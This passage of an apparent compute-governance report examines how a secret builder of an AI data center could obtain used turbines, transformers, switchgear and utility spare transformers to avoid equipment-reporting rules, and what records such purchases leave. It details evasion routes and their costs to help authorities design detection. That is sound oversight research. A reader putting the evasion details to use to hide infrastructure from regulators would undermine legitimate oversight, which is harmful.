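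Independent companies such as Sulzer and EthosEnergy also service turbines, so buyers could avoid a reporting duty that covered only makers' workshops. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, buyers may still prefer the maker because its inspection settles doubts about the machine's condition and its refurbishment makes the turbine eligible for a long-term service agreement. Someone secretly building a cluster might lose both advantages by using an independent shop, but the shop would have its own records of the work.

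Whether a reporting rule would cover all of Crusoe's orders depends on who counts as a maker. GE Vernova sold Crusoe the 29 packages directly, so even a narrow reporting duty would cover that sale. The original manufacturer of a converted engine built its core for an aircraft, and the airline or dealer that later sold it was selling an aviation part. ProEnergy, which converts the engines, would be the first company in the chain to sell a power generator. It would have to report only if the rule covered whoever supplies the finished generating set.

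Reports from generator makers would provide a partial backup. Boom will buy the generators for its turbines, and Baker Hughes (2026) announced an order for 25. Baker Hughes would report Boom as the buyer, so the authority would have to ask Boom where the turbine-generator sets were going. The announcement also named Crusoe as the final customer, but a private order might not identify the final customer.

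Brokers know both sides of a sale but usually don't disclose the names. Poole did not tell Reuters who bought the two small turbines, and Darayus Pardivala of Sulzer would not identify his clients or their sites. Hallador's contract keeps its terms confidential, except for disclosures required by law. A broker or seller bound by similar terms could therefore report a sale if the law required it.

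The serial number on a resold turbine identifies only the first buyer, so inspectors have to trace the later owners one by one. This is even slower if they start from the maker's file rather than a suspected site, since the file may end with a company that no longer exists. Converted jet engines also have service records, because airlines must track the maintenance and running life of engine parts. Those records can identify the engine core and the company that removed it from an aircraft, but not necessarily the data center where it ended up.

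Hallador's purchase created many other records. A bank held the money in escrow, the lenders could ask for proof of ownership and export clearance, and the contract required insurance for 110% of the price. Energy World had to give the buyer a packing list with the contents, size and weight of every crate. Some of these records name a subsidiary, Turtle Creek Equipment, instead of Hallador, so an authority would need to know the beneficial owner to connect them to Hallador. In September 2026, Hallador applied for an air permit, according to Hallador Energy's *Hallador Executes $700M Sale, Record Price Lifts Forward Sales to $3 Billion* (2026).

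Hallador, however, is a listed company that borrowed money, imported its equipment and had good reason to publicise the deal. A secret builder who used its own funds to buy a turbine from a domestic owner might leave no loan file or customs declaration. The turbine would still need gas and produce noise and exhaust. The lack of an air permit could also become evidence, but only after somebody noticed the turbine.

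### A market full of ordinary buyers

A supplier can learn little about a buyer from a second-hand purchase alone. Pardivala told Reuters that Sulzer receives a request for a used turbine for a data center every few weeks. Rural electric cooperatives are also buying refurbished turbines, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, reports sharply higher prices for new, used and refurbished equipment. If suppliers flagged every buyer who wanted a used turbine quickly, most of those flagged would be utilities and openly declared data centers.

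The paperwork around the project is more informative. Hallador named the site when it announced the purchase on 1 June 2026, and the plant entered the regional grid operator's study process the next day. A company that bought 200 MW of turbines and had neither a grid application nor an air permit a year later would deserve a closer look, though there could be an innocent explanation. Some developers run turbines while they wait for a grid connection, and Data Center Frontier describes US regulators tightening their rules in early 2026 to stop large mobile turbines from running for long periods without the proper permits. Others buy before they have settled on a project. Hallador kept the option of reselling its turbines without building anything, in which case the authority would have had to start again with a new owner.

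## Can used transformers, switchgear and chillers replace new ones?

A hidden builder could look for used transformers, switchgear and cooling plant as well as turbines. Ordinary developers already do this because factories take so long to deliver new equipment.

Most public figures on US lead times come from one consultancy, Wood Mackenzie, as reported in Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment* (2026), POWER's *Transformers in 2026* and Channel Dive. The table adds figures from McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative*. Its last row is an estimate by Maddox, which sells transformers, from Capacity's *How smart procurement and supply can beat the transformer bottleneck* (2026). A generator step-up transformer raises a power station's output to grid voltage. Distribution transformers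 include unit transformers.

| Equipment | Lead time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | Over 160 weeks | Early 2026 | Reuters |
| Large power transformers, longest waits | Up to three years | 2026 | Channel Dive |
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Mid-2025 | POWER |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 125 weeks | Late 2025 | Reuters |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, longest waits | Up to 80 weeks | Not stated | McKinsey |
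| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks | Mid-2025 | POWER |
| Distribution transformers | One to two years or longer | 2024 | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Transformers, average (seller's estimate) | 20–30 weeks | March 2026 | Capacity |

Much of the increase in transformer lead times came before 2025. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, cites a rise from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. In July 2026, The Next Web gave the current average as 128 weeks, but that matches the mid-2025 figure and may be a year old. The largest units take longer. Hitachi Energy's chief executive described waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), and a PwC consultant told Reuters that waits for some high-capacity units are as long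 as four years.

Prices have risen too. Wood Mackenzie's figures in POWER show increases since 2019 of 77% for power transformers, 45% for generator step-up units and up to 95% for some distribution transformers. Medium-voltage switchgear has gone up by 50% since 2021. The consultancy expected transformer prices to rise another 4–10% within a year of July 2026. Its *US Data Center Electrical Equipment Market Surges* describes manufacturers demanding 20% more from customers with year-old orders to keep the delivery date. Without a price per MVA, these percentage changes don't show how much a buyer would save on a used transformer.

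Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall short of demand by 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER that there is no shortage. He said he could deliver a substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and he blamed utilities' approved-vendor lists for keeping suppliers like him out. Tarver earns 12–15% on each sale, so he has an interest in saying this, and POWER could not confirm it. But if he is even partly right, a hidden builder may wait less than a utility because it has no vendor list to follow, and so would have less need of the secondary market.

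### Why a large transformer rarely suits a second site

Pereira (2026) says in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy, that makers build only about 1.3 large power transformers per design. A buyer looking for an exact match may therefore find one other unit in the country, or none.

Voltage is the first obstacle. Refound's guide for buyers of used transformers gives the example of a unit made to convert 138 kilovolts to 34.5, which cannot simply replace one made to convert 115 to 34.5. On a 115-kilovolt line, its output would fall in proportion, to 28.75 kilovolts. Because its windings can carry only a certain current, a unit rated at 126 MVA could deliver only about 105 MVA at that voltage. A tap changer adjusts the ratio by changing the number of turns in use, but usually by no more than 5–10% in either direction. At 10%, the output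 would be about 31.9 kilovolts, still 7% low. A unit whose insulation cannot withstand the voltage surges expected at the new site is unusable there, whatever its ratio.

Two transformers that share a load also need compatible winding connections. Some connections shift the output by 30 degrees relative to the input, and others do not. If a builder connected one of each in parallel, the voltage between their outputs would be 2 × sin 15°, or 52% of normal. With equal ratings and the illustrative impedances of 8% and 10% used earlier, that voltage would drive 0.52 / 0.18 = 2.9 times the rated current through both units before the site drew any power. The protective relays would disconnect them at once.

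However, these limits are tighter for a utility replacing a failed unit than for someone building a new site, where the grid fixes the voltage on only one side of the transformer. A builder who finds a sound 138-kilovolt transformer with an unusual output voltage can order unit transformers and switchgear to suit it, though fewer dealers will stock them. Pereira's figure measures the scarcity of exact replacements, so it overstates the difficulty for a hidden builder.

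A transformer can also have several ratings. Refound describes a nameplate marked 100/133/167 MVA, where the first number applies with natural cooling and the others with successive stages of fans or pumps running. A hypothetical reporting threshold of 110 MVA would cover this transformer if the rule used its highest rating, but not if it used its lowest.

Large transformers are hard to move. The heaviest weigh about 400 tons, according to Pereira, though those in the 100 MW reference case would be much lighter. A crew drains the oil, removes the radiators and the bushings (the insulated terminals on top), and fills the tank with dry gas for the journey. At the new site, another crew reassembles the unit, refills it with oil under vacuum and tests it for damage. The site also needs a foundation that can support the weight and hold any leaked oil.

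There may be few large used units for sale. Transformers come onto the market when power stations and factories close, but Reuters reports that the industry is delaying power plant retirements and that utilities are refurbishing older transformers for their own use. Cancelled projects may be a growing source of unused units. The Next Web cites analyses suggesting that up to half of planned US data center projects have been delayed or cancelled, but does not give separate figures for the two.

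### How much life the insulation has left

A transformer has almost no moving parts, and its copper and steel can last for many decades, so its life usually depends on the paper wrapped around the windings. The paper is made of cellulose, chains of glucose units that heat, water and oxygen gradually break. New insulating paper averages 1,000 or more units per chain. Once the average falls to around 200, the paper is so brittle that the forces during a short circuit can tear it, and engineers usually treat this as the end of the paper's life.

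Heat has the largest effect. The loading guide of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, gives the rate of ageing for modern heat-resistant paper as

F = exp[15,000/383 − 15,000/(T + 273)],

where T is the temperature in °C at the hottest point of the winding. The rate is 1 at 110°C, about 2 at 117°C and about 0.2 at 95°C. One benchmark in the guide is a life of 180,000 hours, or 20.5 years, at a constant 110°C. Utilities often run transformers at half load so that one can take over from another, which keeps them far cooler than that. A lightly loaded 40-year-old unit may therefore have more life left than a 15-year-old one from a busy factory.

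A hidden builder might also accept a transformer that a utility would reject. A unit with only 10% of its benchmark life left, or 18,000 hours at 110°C, would last about two years if run constantly at that temperature. At 95°C, it would last about ten years, and the builder would probably have replaced the chips by then. These illustrative figures assume dry paper insulation; wet paper ages several times faster. Weak paper can also fail suddenly after a nearby short circuit, and the builder would then have to join the queue for a replacement.

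National statistics do not show how many old transformers are still usable. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traced the often-quoted average age of 38 to 40 years for large US transformers to estimates that industry participants gave at a trade hearing in 2011, not to a dataset of individual units. An authority that wanted to know how many large transformers could be sold or transferred would first have to count them.

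Buyers judge a used transformer mostly by its oil. In dissolved gas analysis, a laboratory measures the gases that faults produce as they break down oil and paper. Acetylene suggests arcing, ethylene suggests very hot metal, and carbon monoxide can come from overheated paper. Several years of results are much more useful than one sample, because a steady level may be harmless while a rising one suggests an active fault.

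A second oil test measures furans, compounds that paper releases as it decays. A widely used formula for ordinary paper estimates the average chain length as (1.51 − log₁₀ C) / 0.0035, where C is the concentration of the main furan in parts per million. A reading of 1 gives about 430 units per chain, and a reading of 5 gives about 230, close to the end of the paper's life. Heat-resistant paper releases less furan, so the formula would overstate its condition. New or freshly filtered oil also contains little gas or furan, so a careful buyer asks for results from before the seller treated the oil.

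The most direct test of a used transformer's insulation is to measure the length of the cellulose chains in its paper. Someone has to switch off the transformer, open it and cut a sample, usually from an accessible lead instead of the hottest part of the winding. Buyers rarely do this unless the unit is already in a workshop. Guidance from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, is meant to help plant managers spot when failure is beginning, early enough to plan for refurbishment or replacement.

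### Drying, rewinding and retesting

Old transformers often need drying, and filtering the oil removes little of the water. According to figures in Prolec GE Waukesha's *Spare Transformer Management General Maintenance Life Extension Considerations* (2024), oil makes up 90% of the weight of a transformer's insulation but holds only 1% of its water, with the rest in the paper and pressed board. In an illustrative unit with 40 tonnes of oil and 4.4 tonnes of solid insulation at 3% moisture, the solids would hold about 130 kilograms of water and the oil less than 1.5 kilograms.

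To remove water from the insulation, a crew heats it and applies a vacuum, repeating the cycle as water moves slowly out of the thick parts. This can take days or weeks on site. A factory oven is faster and more thorough, but the transformer has to travel there and back. Drying reduces the risk of gas bubbles, which form at lower temperatures in wet insulation and can lead to an electrical breakdown. It also slows further ageing, but it cannot rejoin cellulose chains that have already broken.

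If a transformer's insulating paper is too weak, a workshop can replace the windings. Workers lift the core and coils out of the tank, remove the old windings, wind new ones with fresh paper, then reassemble, dry and test the unit. This reuses the core, which is made of the special electrical steel that transformer factories are short of, but it still takes copper, insulation and skilled winders, who are also scarce. The workshop can wind the new coils for a different voltage, within the space the core allows, so the rebuilt unit may suit a site that the original did not.

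Retesting checks whether a transformer is safe to energise. Maddox's *Guide to Transformer Testing Standards* lists turns ratio and winding resistance among the tests on the company's remanufactured units, along with impedance, load loss and no-load loss for most types. A wrong ratio can reveal shorted turns, high resistance can reveal a bad joint, and a changed impedance suggests the windings have moved. *Testing Power Transformers*, a guide for field crews, adds tests of the bushings and the tap changer. A transformer with badly aged paper insulation could pass many of these tests, so its oil history also matters.

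### Unit transformers from a dealer's yard

Unit transformers are much easier to replace with used or stocked ones. Data centers tend to use a few common sizes, although Pereira counts more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformer in the United States, many of which reflect individual utilities' preferences. A photograph in Capacity shows a 2.5 MVA Maddox transformer, the same rating as the 64 in the reference case, at a data center in South Carolina. A builder could also mix several models, since unit transformers don't have to match closely.

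The figures on dealers' stock are claims by a seller, Maddox, made in interviews and promotional articles. The company says it has thousands of transformers in yards across the United States. According to Data Centre Magazine's *How Data Centres Should Approach Transformer Procurement*, these include new units built in advance, and they come with a five-year warranty. If the stock were 3,000 transformers (an invented number), the reference case would take about 2% of it.

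Maddox also takes old transformers off the grid, strips them and rebuilds them. Its chief commercial officer, Mac Spiller, told Capacity he hopes this business will grow, which suggests it is still a minor part of sales. He gave no price or turnaround time for a rebuilt unit, so it is unclear how much money or time a buyer would save compared with buying new. The size of the wider resale market is also uncertain. More than half of US distribution transformers, or roughly 40 million, are past their expected service life, but most are small units on poles or in residential streets and would be no use to a cluster.

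New unit transformers may now arrive fast enough to make used ones unnecessary. Spiller puts the average wait at 20 to 30 weeks, half what he says it was a year earlier. McKinsey gives a longer wait of up to 50 weeks for transformers of unspecified size, and Wood Mackenzie put critical data center equipment at 18 to 36 months in April 2026, according to Marshall's *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (2026). Wood Mackenzie had also expected the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the usual outdoor type for a data center, to get worse. A dealer with stock has an incentive to say that supply is easing, but its customers could quickly check the delivery date.

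An authority watching total sales would not notice one hidden cluster's purchase of 64 transformers on either of two market estimates. Wood Mackenzie counts 1,573 pad-mounted transformers for the largest cloud companies' US data centers in 2025, rising to 9,395 in 2030. The reference case would be 4% of the 2025 number and 0.7% of the 2030 number, so it would be even harder to notice from 2030. Data Centre Magazine says data centers will need 74 GW of three-phase transformers in 2026 alone. At 2.5 MVA each, the 64 transformers total 160 MVA, or about 0.2% of that. Wood Mackenzie's 1,573 units would total only about 4 GVA at the same size, so the two estimates differ nearly twentyfold. They cover different years and types of customer, but that hardly explains the gap.

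Dealers' storage services would also complicate reporting. Maddox keeps finished transformers until a customer's site is ready, so a report filed at the time of sale could give the dealer's yard as the delivery address. Developers have good commercial reasons to use such storage, since STL Partners, a consultancy, estimates that a month's delay to a data center costs about $14.2 million. As with reserved production slots, the seller would have to update the report later, when the equipment left the yard.

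### Switchgear, generators and chillers

Medium-voltage switchgear is common in the resale trade because workshops can clean, adjust and test a circuit breaker without rebuilding the whole assembly. But the breaker has to fit its cubicle, and each maker's design differs, so used breakers sell best to owners of the same model. Owners of gas-insulated switchgear and high-voltage breakers depend more on the maker for seals and other parts. A new owner of a modern protective relay may also need the maker's help to reset passwords or update the software, which gives the maker a chance to learn where the relay is.

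Diesel generators are among the easiest items to resell. A backup unit may run for only a few dozen hours a year, so a 15-year-old one can have very little wear. Independent mechanics can service most engines, though some electronic controllers need the maker's software. An engine used only for testing and emergencies may lack the emissions equipment required for continuous use, and running a cluster on diesel would take enormous fuel deliveries. Used generators are therefore more likely to supply a hidden site's backup power than its main power.

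Chillers are also often resold, but their condition is harder to judge than a generator's. Compressors wear, tubes corrode and older models may use refrigerants that regulators are phasing out. A chiller's control boards and variable-speed drives often come from its original maker. This reliance on the maker matters less for a cluster like Schneider Electric's GB200 design, which mainly uses fluid coolers. These consist mostly of coils, pumps and fans, and have fewer parts that only one company can supply.

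Changing chip designs limit how much of this equipment a new cluster can reuse. McKinsey notes that data center designs now change at least once a year, and that a move to 800-volt direct current at the racks could force redesigns of the surrounding equipment. Low-voltage switchboards from an older data center might then be useless in a new hall. Medium-voltage switchgear and generators are further from the chips, so they should stay usable longer.

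### Records that a resale leaves

Used equipment has more records than new equipment, but almost all of them are in private files. The table shows what a US authority could learn from each record and whether a public body already receives it.

| Record | What it can reveal | Does a public body routinely receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate | Maker, serial number, rating, voltages, impedance and weight | No |
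| Factory and resale test reports | Measured values for one unit, and who tested it | No |
| Oil laboratory results | Serial number, sampling dates and the customer's name | No |
| Rail clearance request | Size, weight and route of a heavy load | No, the railway has it |
| Road permit for an oversize load | Haulier, weight, route and date | Yes, state or local road agencies |
| Customs declaration | Importer, type of equipment and value | Yes, if it crossed a border |

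Test reports can identify a transformer even if its nameplate is missing. Two units of the same design differ slightly in their measured losses, resistance and impedance, so inspectors could compare new measurements with the maker's test report. This is less reliable after a rebuild, because new windings change the values and the workshop may fit a new nameplate. A rule requiring workshops to record the old serial number beside the new one would keep rebuilt units traceable.

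The laboratory that tests a transformer's oil may be the only outside company that receives information about the transformer every year. It usually knows the serial number because customers track results by unit, but it has no reason to check where the sample came from. It might find 64 new serial numbers from one unfamiliar customer odd, but they could just as easily belong to a factory or an ordinary data center as to an AI cluster, and the laboratory has no duty to report them to anyone.

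Rail and road records are better evidence of where a large transformer went. HLI (2016) explains that US railways ask for the dimensions, weight and load type of an outsize shipment before they clear it, and review it further if it is wider than 13 feet, weighs 500,000 pounds or more, or needs a special railcar such as a Schnabel car, which suspends the load between its two halves. The road permit for the last part of the journey gives a route and a date, but it may name the haulier instead of the owner, and each state has its own files. Unit transformers need no such permit, so the equipment easiest to buy from a dealer's stock also leaves the fewest public records.

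## Could a builder draw on the spare transformers that utilities hold?

Besides closed power stations and cancelled projects, a hidden builder could look to electric utilities, which keep spare large transformers in case one fails. The makers sold these spares years ago, so a builder who obtained one would not have to place an order that a maker could report. But the builder would need a utility to give one up.

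### Why utilities keep spares and how they share them

A utility that loses a large power transformer and has no spare may wait years for a new one. GAO interviewed officials from ten utilities for *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) and found that most of the utilities keep spare equipment. "Cold" spares sit unused in a yard or substation. "Hot" spares carry power, but the grid can manage without them. Some utilities can also move a transformer from a less important substation to a critical one. An authority that counted only cold spares would therefore underestimate how many transformers a utility could release.

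Officials quoted prices as high as $10 million for a large transformer, and some said their utilities could not afford a spare. Utilities can spread the cost by sharing spares. In its 2021 summary *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs*, the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, describes four programmes: SpareConnect, Grid Assurance, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) and RESTORE, a regional agreement to share equipment after transmission outages.

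FERC, which regulates interstate transmission, set out the terms of two of them in detail: STEP in *Order on Application for Blanket Authorization for Transfers of Jurisdictional Facilities* (2006) and RESTORE in *Order Authorizing Acquisition and Disposition of Jurisdictional Facilities* (2018). The membership figures in the table are GAO's, from late 2022 and early 2023.

| Programme | Who may draw | What event permits it | Who approves | What record it leaves |
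|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | 57 transmission owners | Terrorist attack on a substation and a presidential emergency declaration | FERC and, where necessary, state regulators, both in advance | Filings with FERC within 30 days and again within six months |
| SpareConnect | 120 owners of transmission or generation | Emergency or other non-routine failure | The two companies, between themselves | No central database |
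| Grid Assurance | 31 subscribing companies | Self-declared event, such as an attack, earthquake or severe storm | No prior FERC approval | Grid Assurance's stock records, and a rate filing if the buyer wants its customers to pay |
| RESTORE | 18 companies with 40 utilities | Catastrophe that cuts off customers or threatens grid stability | A committee of members, within five days; FERC in advance | Notices to members, and the same two FERC filings as STEP |

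STEP has the narrowest trigger. AEP (2007), a utility group's filing with Kentucky's regulator, describes it as "deliberate, documented terrorism" that destroys a substation or disables it for a long time. A member that suffers such an attack can require the others to sell it their committed spares. EEI administers the programme, but the members run it, according to EEI's *Emergency Response Programs Playbooks*. The *RESTORE Agreement* (2017) likewise lets only participants buy spares, and only after a triggering event.

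A data center company does not normally own part of the transmission grid, so it could not join STEP, Grid Assurance or RESTORE. But SpareConnect's members include merchant generators, which sell power from their own plants, and a builder with a power station might qualify. SpareConnect only puts members in touch with each other, so it might have no record of a sale that followed. Membership gives no right to equipment, though, and the builder would have to persuade another owner that it had an emergency.

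The filings with FERC are a limited safeguard. In the 2018 order, FERC wrote that it "does not intend to notice or act on these filings." They would help an authority that asked for them, but it may be that nobody routinely checks them for unusual entries.

### How many spares exist, and would they fit?

No national count of large spares appears to be public. The best available figure is EEI's statement that companies individually own "hundreds" of spare transformers. STEP added few at first. In 2006, its members expected to buy 21 to 31 more for a total of $50 million to $75 million, or about $2.4 million each.

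The pools are small because they are meant to help one badly damaged member recover. STEP's formula calculates how many transformers the most vulnerable member would need if it lost its five most critical substations. The aim is to let its grid meet peak demand, though the grid might become unstable if anything else failed. For each class of equipment, RESTORE takes the most units that any one member would need from outside and adds 20%. If that need were five transformers (an invented number), the pool would hold six. A builder who took two would remove a third of the pool, giving the other members good reason to ask where they went.

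The US government has considered holding its own transformer reserve several times. In 2017 the Department of Energy recommended relying on voluntary industry programmes instead. A 2021 law then required the department to assess the available inventory by May 2022, but in July 2023 GAO found that it had not finished. Some utility officials told GAO that the government could survey utilities and share a list of spares, which suggests that no such list existed.

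NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) recommended a "virtual" reserve with the government as buyer of last resort, according to NEMA (2024), which represents electrical manufacturers. Utility Dive notes that this would not be a physical reserve. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* still listed a version for smaller transformers as an option for Congress. Under that version, the government would set a quota and buy any part of it that the market did not. This would mainly keep factories busy, and a builder would have no stock to draw on unless the government had to buy some.

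Sources disagree about how interchangeable spare transformers are. EEI describes the equipment in each of STEP's voltage classes as generally interchangeable, while industry officials told GAO that a spare can rarely replace more than one specific large transformer. Both may be right, because a utility in a blackout will accept a poor match that it would reject in a planned purchase. Pereira reports that the Department of Energy is working on an interchangeability matrix, which could also help an authority estimate how many spares would suit a data center.

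STEP's spares would be a poor fit for a data center builder. EEI lists eight voltage classes, from 500/230 kilovolts down to 138/69, and the lower voltage is at least 69 kilovolts in all of them. A data center's switchgear usually needs 35 kilovolts or less. A builder who obtained a STEP transformer would therefore need a second large transformer for the next step down, and the maker of the second one might have to report it.

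Generator step-up transformers, which SpareConnect covers, are a closer fit. Power stations generally produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts, and a transformer can work in either direction, so a suitable unit could step grid power down to a voltage the site can use. Engineers would first have to check its winding connections and voltage control. Owners would probably be reluctant to give up these spares, since new ones take especially long to arrive.

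Canadian companies can join STEP and SpareConnect. Comparable formal pools outside North America are hard to find in public documents, although utilities elsewhere may well lend equipment informally.

### A utility sells surplus stock

There also seem to be no public figures on how often utilities sell large spares to outsiders, but the sharing agreements show what a member may do. STEP's list of permitted disposals includes replacing an old or obsolete spare and helping another utility that has lost a transformer, but not selling a good spare to a developer. RESTORE is more permissive. A member can sell a committed spare at any time except in the aftermath of a triggering event, provided it promptly tells the committee and tries to replace the unit within 18 months. A utility can also sell spares it has not committed to any programme, and it does not have to tell the other members.

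Federal approval might not be necessary either. In 2006, utilities needed FERC's consent to dispose of transmission equipment worth more than $10 million. The two 126 MVA transformers in the reference case would be worth $8 million, assuming an illustrative $4 million each. STEP's members expected the limit to apply to the combined value of transformers sold together, so a larger sale could exceed it. They also argued that FERC had no jurisdiction over a spare that had never carried power, but FERC declined to decide the point.

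As with used turbines, manufacturers' reports would not include the utility's sale of its spare, but they might later include a replacement order with the utility as the buyer. If manufacturers had to report orders when they were placed, a utility that wanted to replace its spare quickly might reorder within weeks, and the report would arrive before the builder had finished installing the old transformer. If they reported only on delivery, the report would come about two and a half years after the order, given the average lead time of 128 weeks, and the cluster could have been running for most of that time.

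A utility could also buy the replacement first and then sell the old transformer as surplus, and its order would look like routine renewal. Utilities told GAO that they reserve factory slots by year and order ahead of schedule, sometimes retiring older transformers early. If the spare really was surplus, the utility would not order a replacement.

Even a prompt report would be hard to interpret. Suppose a utility orders an average of five large transformers a year, each independently of the others (an invented case). It would order seven or more in about 24% of years by chance alone, so two extra orders would be little evidence of a diversion to a cluster. A 1 GW cluster would need about eleven transformers of 126 MVA. Replacing them would raise the year's total to 16, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 years. Real orders are less regular, because utilities buy in batches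 and demand is growing, but replacement orders are clearly a more useful signal for very large clusters.

An authority could learn more from utilities' transformer orders by checking the reason for each one. A utility normally needs a large transformer because one has failed, grown old or become too small, or because it is building a new substation. If none of these reasons explains an order and the utility's stock of spares has fallen, the authority would have grounds to ask the utility about it. GAO notes that one US grid operator already requires its utilities to describe their spare inventories and sharing agreements.

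### The site is an ordinary customer

A utility that supplies a site at medium voltage can install one of its own spares in the substation instead of ordering a new transformer. Even STEP lets a member put a committed spare into service for its own use if doing so follows "Good Utility Practice" and the member replaces the unit within 18 months. Whether speeding up one customer's connection meets that standard is open to argument.

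The utility has a strong commercial reason to release a spare transformer. A load of 120 MW running all year uses about 1.05 million megawatt-hours, worth $74 million at the illustrative price of $70 per megawatt-hour used earlier. Each month's delay would cost the utility about $6 million in sales, though it would also save the cost of supplying the power. Keeping a transformer worth a few million dollars for an emergency could look expensive by comparison.

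The replacement order would name only the utility, which could honestly attribute it to growth in demand. The evidence about the builder would be in the utility's own files: a connection agreement, a load forecast and meter readings. A private builder could lie about what the electricity was for, but the meter would still record how much it used.

### A state directs its own utility

A state that wants a secret cluster can order a utility it controls to supply the transformers. Even STEP's contract lets members dispose of a spare when a public authority requires it. A state-owned utility could also release hot spares or take transformers from less important substations, so its yards might look as full as before.

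Foreign makers' reports would show only a utility buying transformers for its grid, possibly years before anyone planned the cluster. The state can also put off replacing the spares for as long as it is willing to run a weaker grid. A private utility would have to justify that decision to regulators and customers, but a government could keep it secret.

An authority could still compare the number of transformers the utility has bought with the number it uses. Suppose foreign makers' records list 60 large transformers delivered over ten years, while satellite images and published grid plans account for 52 (again invented numbers). The other eight could be spares, and inspectors could ask to see them. Without a visit, the authority could not distinguish a spare in a warehouse from a transformer feeding a hidden site. The comparison would also miss transformers from domestic factories.

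### What the utility gives up

The most direct risk of releasing a spare is that a transformer fails before the replacement arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that one spare covers 20 transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one fails is about 39% over a 128-week wait, compared with about 17% over the 50-week wait that was usual in 2021. A failure need not cause a blackout, because the utility may be able to reroute power or borrow a transformer. But the longer wait makes utilities less willing to part with spares just when a builder would find them most useful.

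A member of STEP or RESTORE would also risk breaking its contract. Both agreements give members 18 months to replace a transformer, about a year less than the average wait for a new one. To meet that limit, the utility would need to have a new one on order already or find a much faster supplier. It could not leave the programme quickly, since STEP requires two years' notice and RESTORE requires one year's notice after an initial two-year commitment.

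The sale would also affect the utility's accounts. State regulators decide whether a utility can recover the cost of a spare from its customers, and some utilities told GAO they feared that regulators would refuse. Suppose an old spare has a book value of $1.5 million and a new one costs $6 million (invented figures). If the utility sold the spare at book value, it or its customers would have to pay the other $4.5 million for a replacement. STEP addresses this by letting the seller charge either book value or replacement cost, plus transport and tax. A utility selling to a hidden builder would presumably demand at least the replacement cost.

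Subscribers to Grid Assurance buy spare transformers at the company's original cost, according to a presentation by Fridley. But AEP says that FERC's assurance that such a purchase is prudent applies after a qualifying event. If a subscriber bought a transformer for a developer without a qualifying event, it could not rely on that assurance when it asked its customers to pay.

Regulators would scrutinise a sale more closely if the utility and the builder belonged to the same corporate group. When a sale needs FERC's approval, FERC must consider whether the utility's customers would be subsidising an affiliate that is not a utility. This test covers transactions such as selling a spare cheaply to a sister company's data center.

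Releasing a spare also means that more people know about the sale. Grid planners must agree to give up the backup, and accountants must remove the asset from the books. A spare may also have several owners. Utilities can split the cost of a transformer under the Pooled Inventory Management programme, so one of them could hardly sell it without the others noticing.

The haulier would also know about the move. One utility told GAO that it paid more than $400,000 to move a large transformer about 275 miles by road. Only ten Schnabel railcars in the United States, which carry the largest units, were dedicated to the electrical industry in April 2023, so an authority would have very few operators to ask about an unexplained journey.

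## What does each route cost the evader?

The routes described so far differ in price, speed, reliability and the number of people who learn about the purchase. Someone testing a reporting rule can compare them by adding up four costs:

cost of a route = ΔP + D × V + L + p × K

- ΔP is the price difference from ordinary new equipment. It is negative if the route is cheaper.
- D is the delay in months compared with an honest buyer, and V is the value of a month.
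- L is the cost of lost reliability and efficiency over the cluster's working life, taken here as five years.
- p is the chance that the purchases lead the authority to the cluster, and K is what the builder would then lose.

### Power equipment as a share of the cluster

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a complete AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works account for the other $12 billion. The 100 MW reference case would therefore cost about $3.8 billion, including chips.

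Other US estimates are mostly higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an apparently lower estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt from Bernstein, an investment research firm. Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes cooling and losses, because its price of $5.9 million per rack implies one rack for every 169 kilowatts, and a GB200 rack draws at most 132 kilowatts. On that basis, the reference case, with its 120 MW site load, would cost $4.2 billion. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia has given $50–60 billion. The calculations below use Epoch AI's lower figure, so if anything they overstate the importance of power equipment.

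The table applies Bernstein's percentages to a $3.8 billion cluster.

| Equipment | Share of total cost | Cost for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Generators and turbines | About 6% | $228 million |
| Transformers | About 5% | $190 million |
| Battery backup units | About 4% | $152 million |
| All mechanical and electrical systems | Close to one-third | About $1.25 billion |

The transformer figure is hard to reconcile with the equipment list. At the illustrative price of $4 million each used earlier, the two large power transformers would cost $8 million. The 64 unit transformers would then have to cost about $2.8 million each to make up the rest, which is more than utilities expected to pay for much larger spares in 2006. Bernstein's category probably includes other equipment. If a unit transformer cost $150,000 (again illustrative), all 66 transformers would cost about $18 million, or 0.5% of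 the cluster's cost.

A second source gives a similar share for power equipment as a whole. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates construction costs at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding AI chips, with power infrastructure making up 21%. For 100 MW, power infrastructure would cost about $190 million to $490 million, or 5–10% of the total when Epoch AI's $2.6 billion for servers and networking is included.

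A site that generates its own power spends more. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a power plant for 1 GW of IT load typically costs about $5 billion. That implies $500 million for the reference case, which matches the top of Reuters' price range for 200 MW of new turbines. The plant would bring the cluster's total cost to $4.3 billion and account for 12% of it.

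### Would a doubled price deter?

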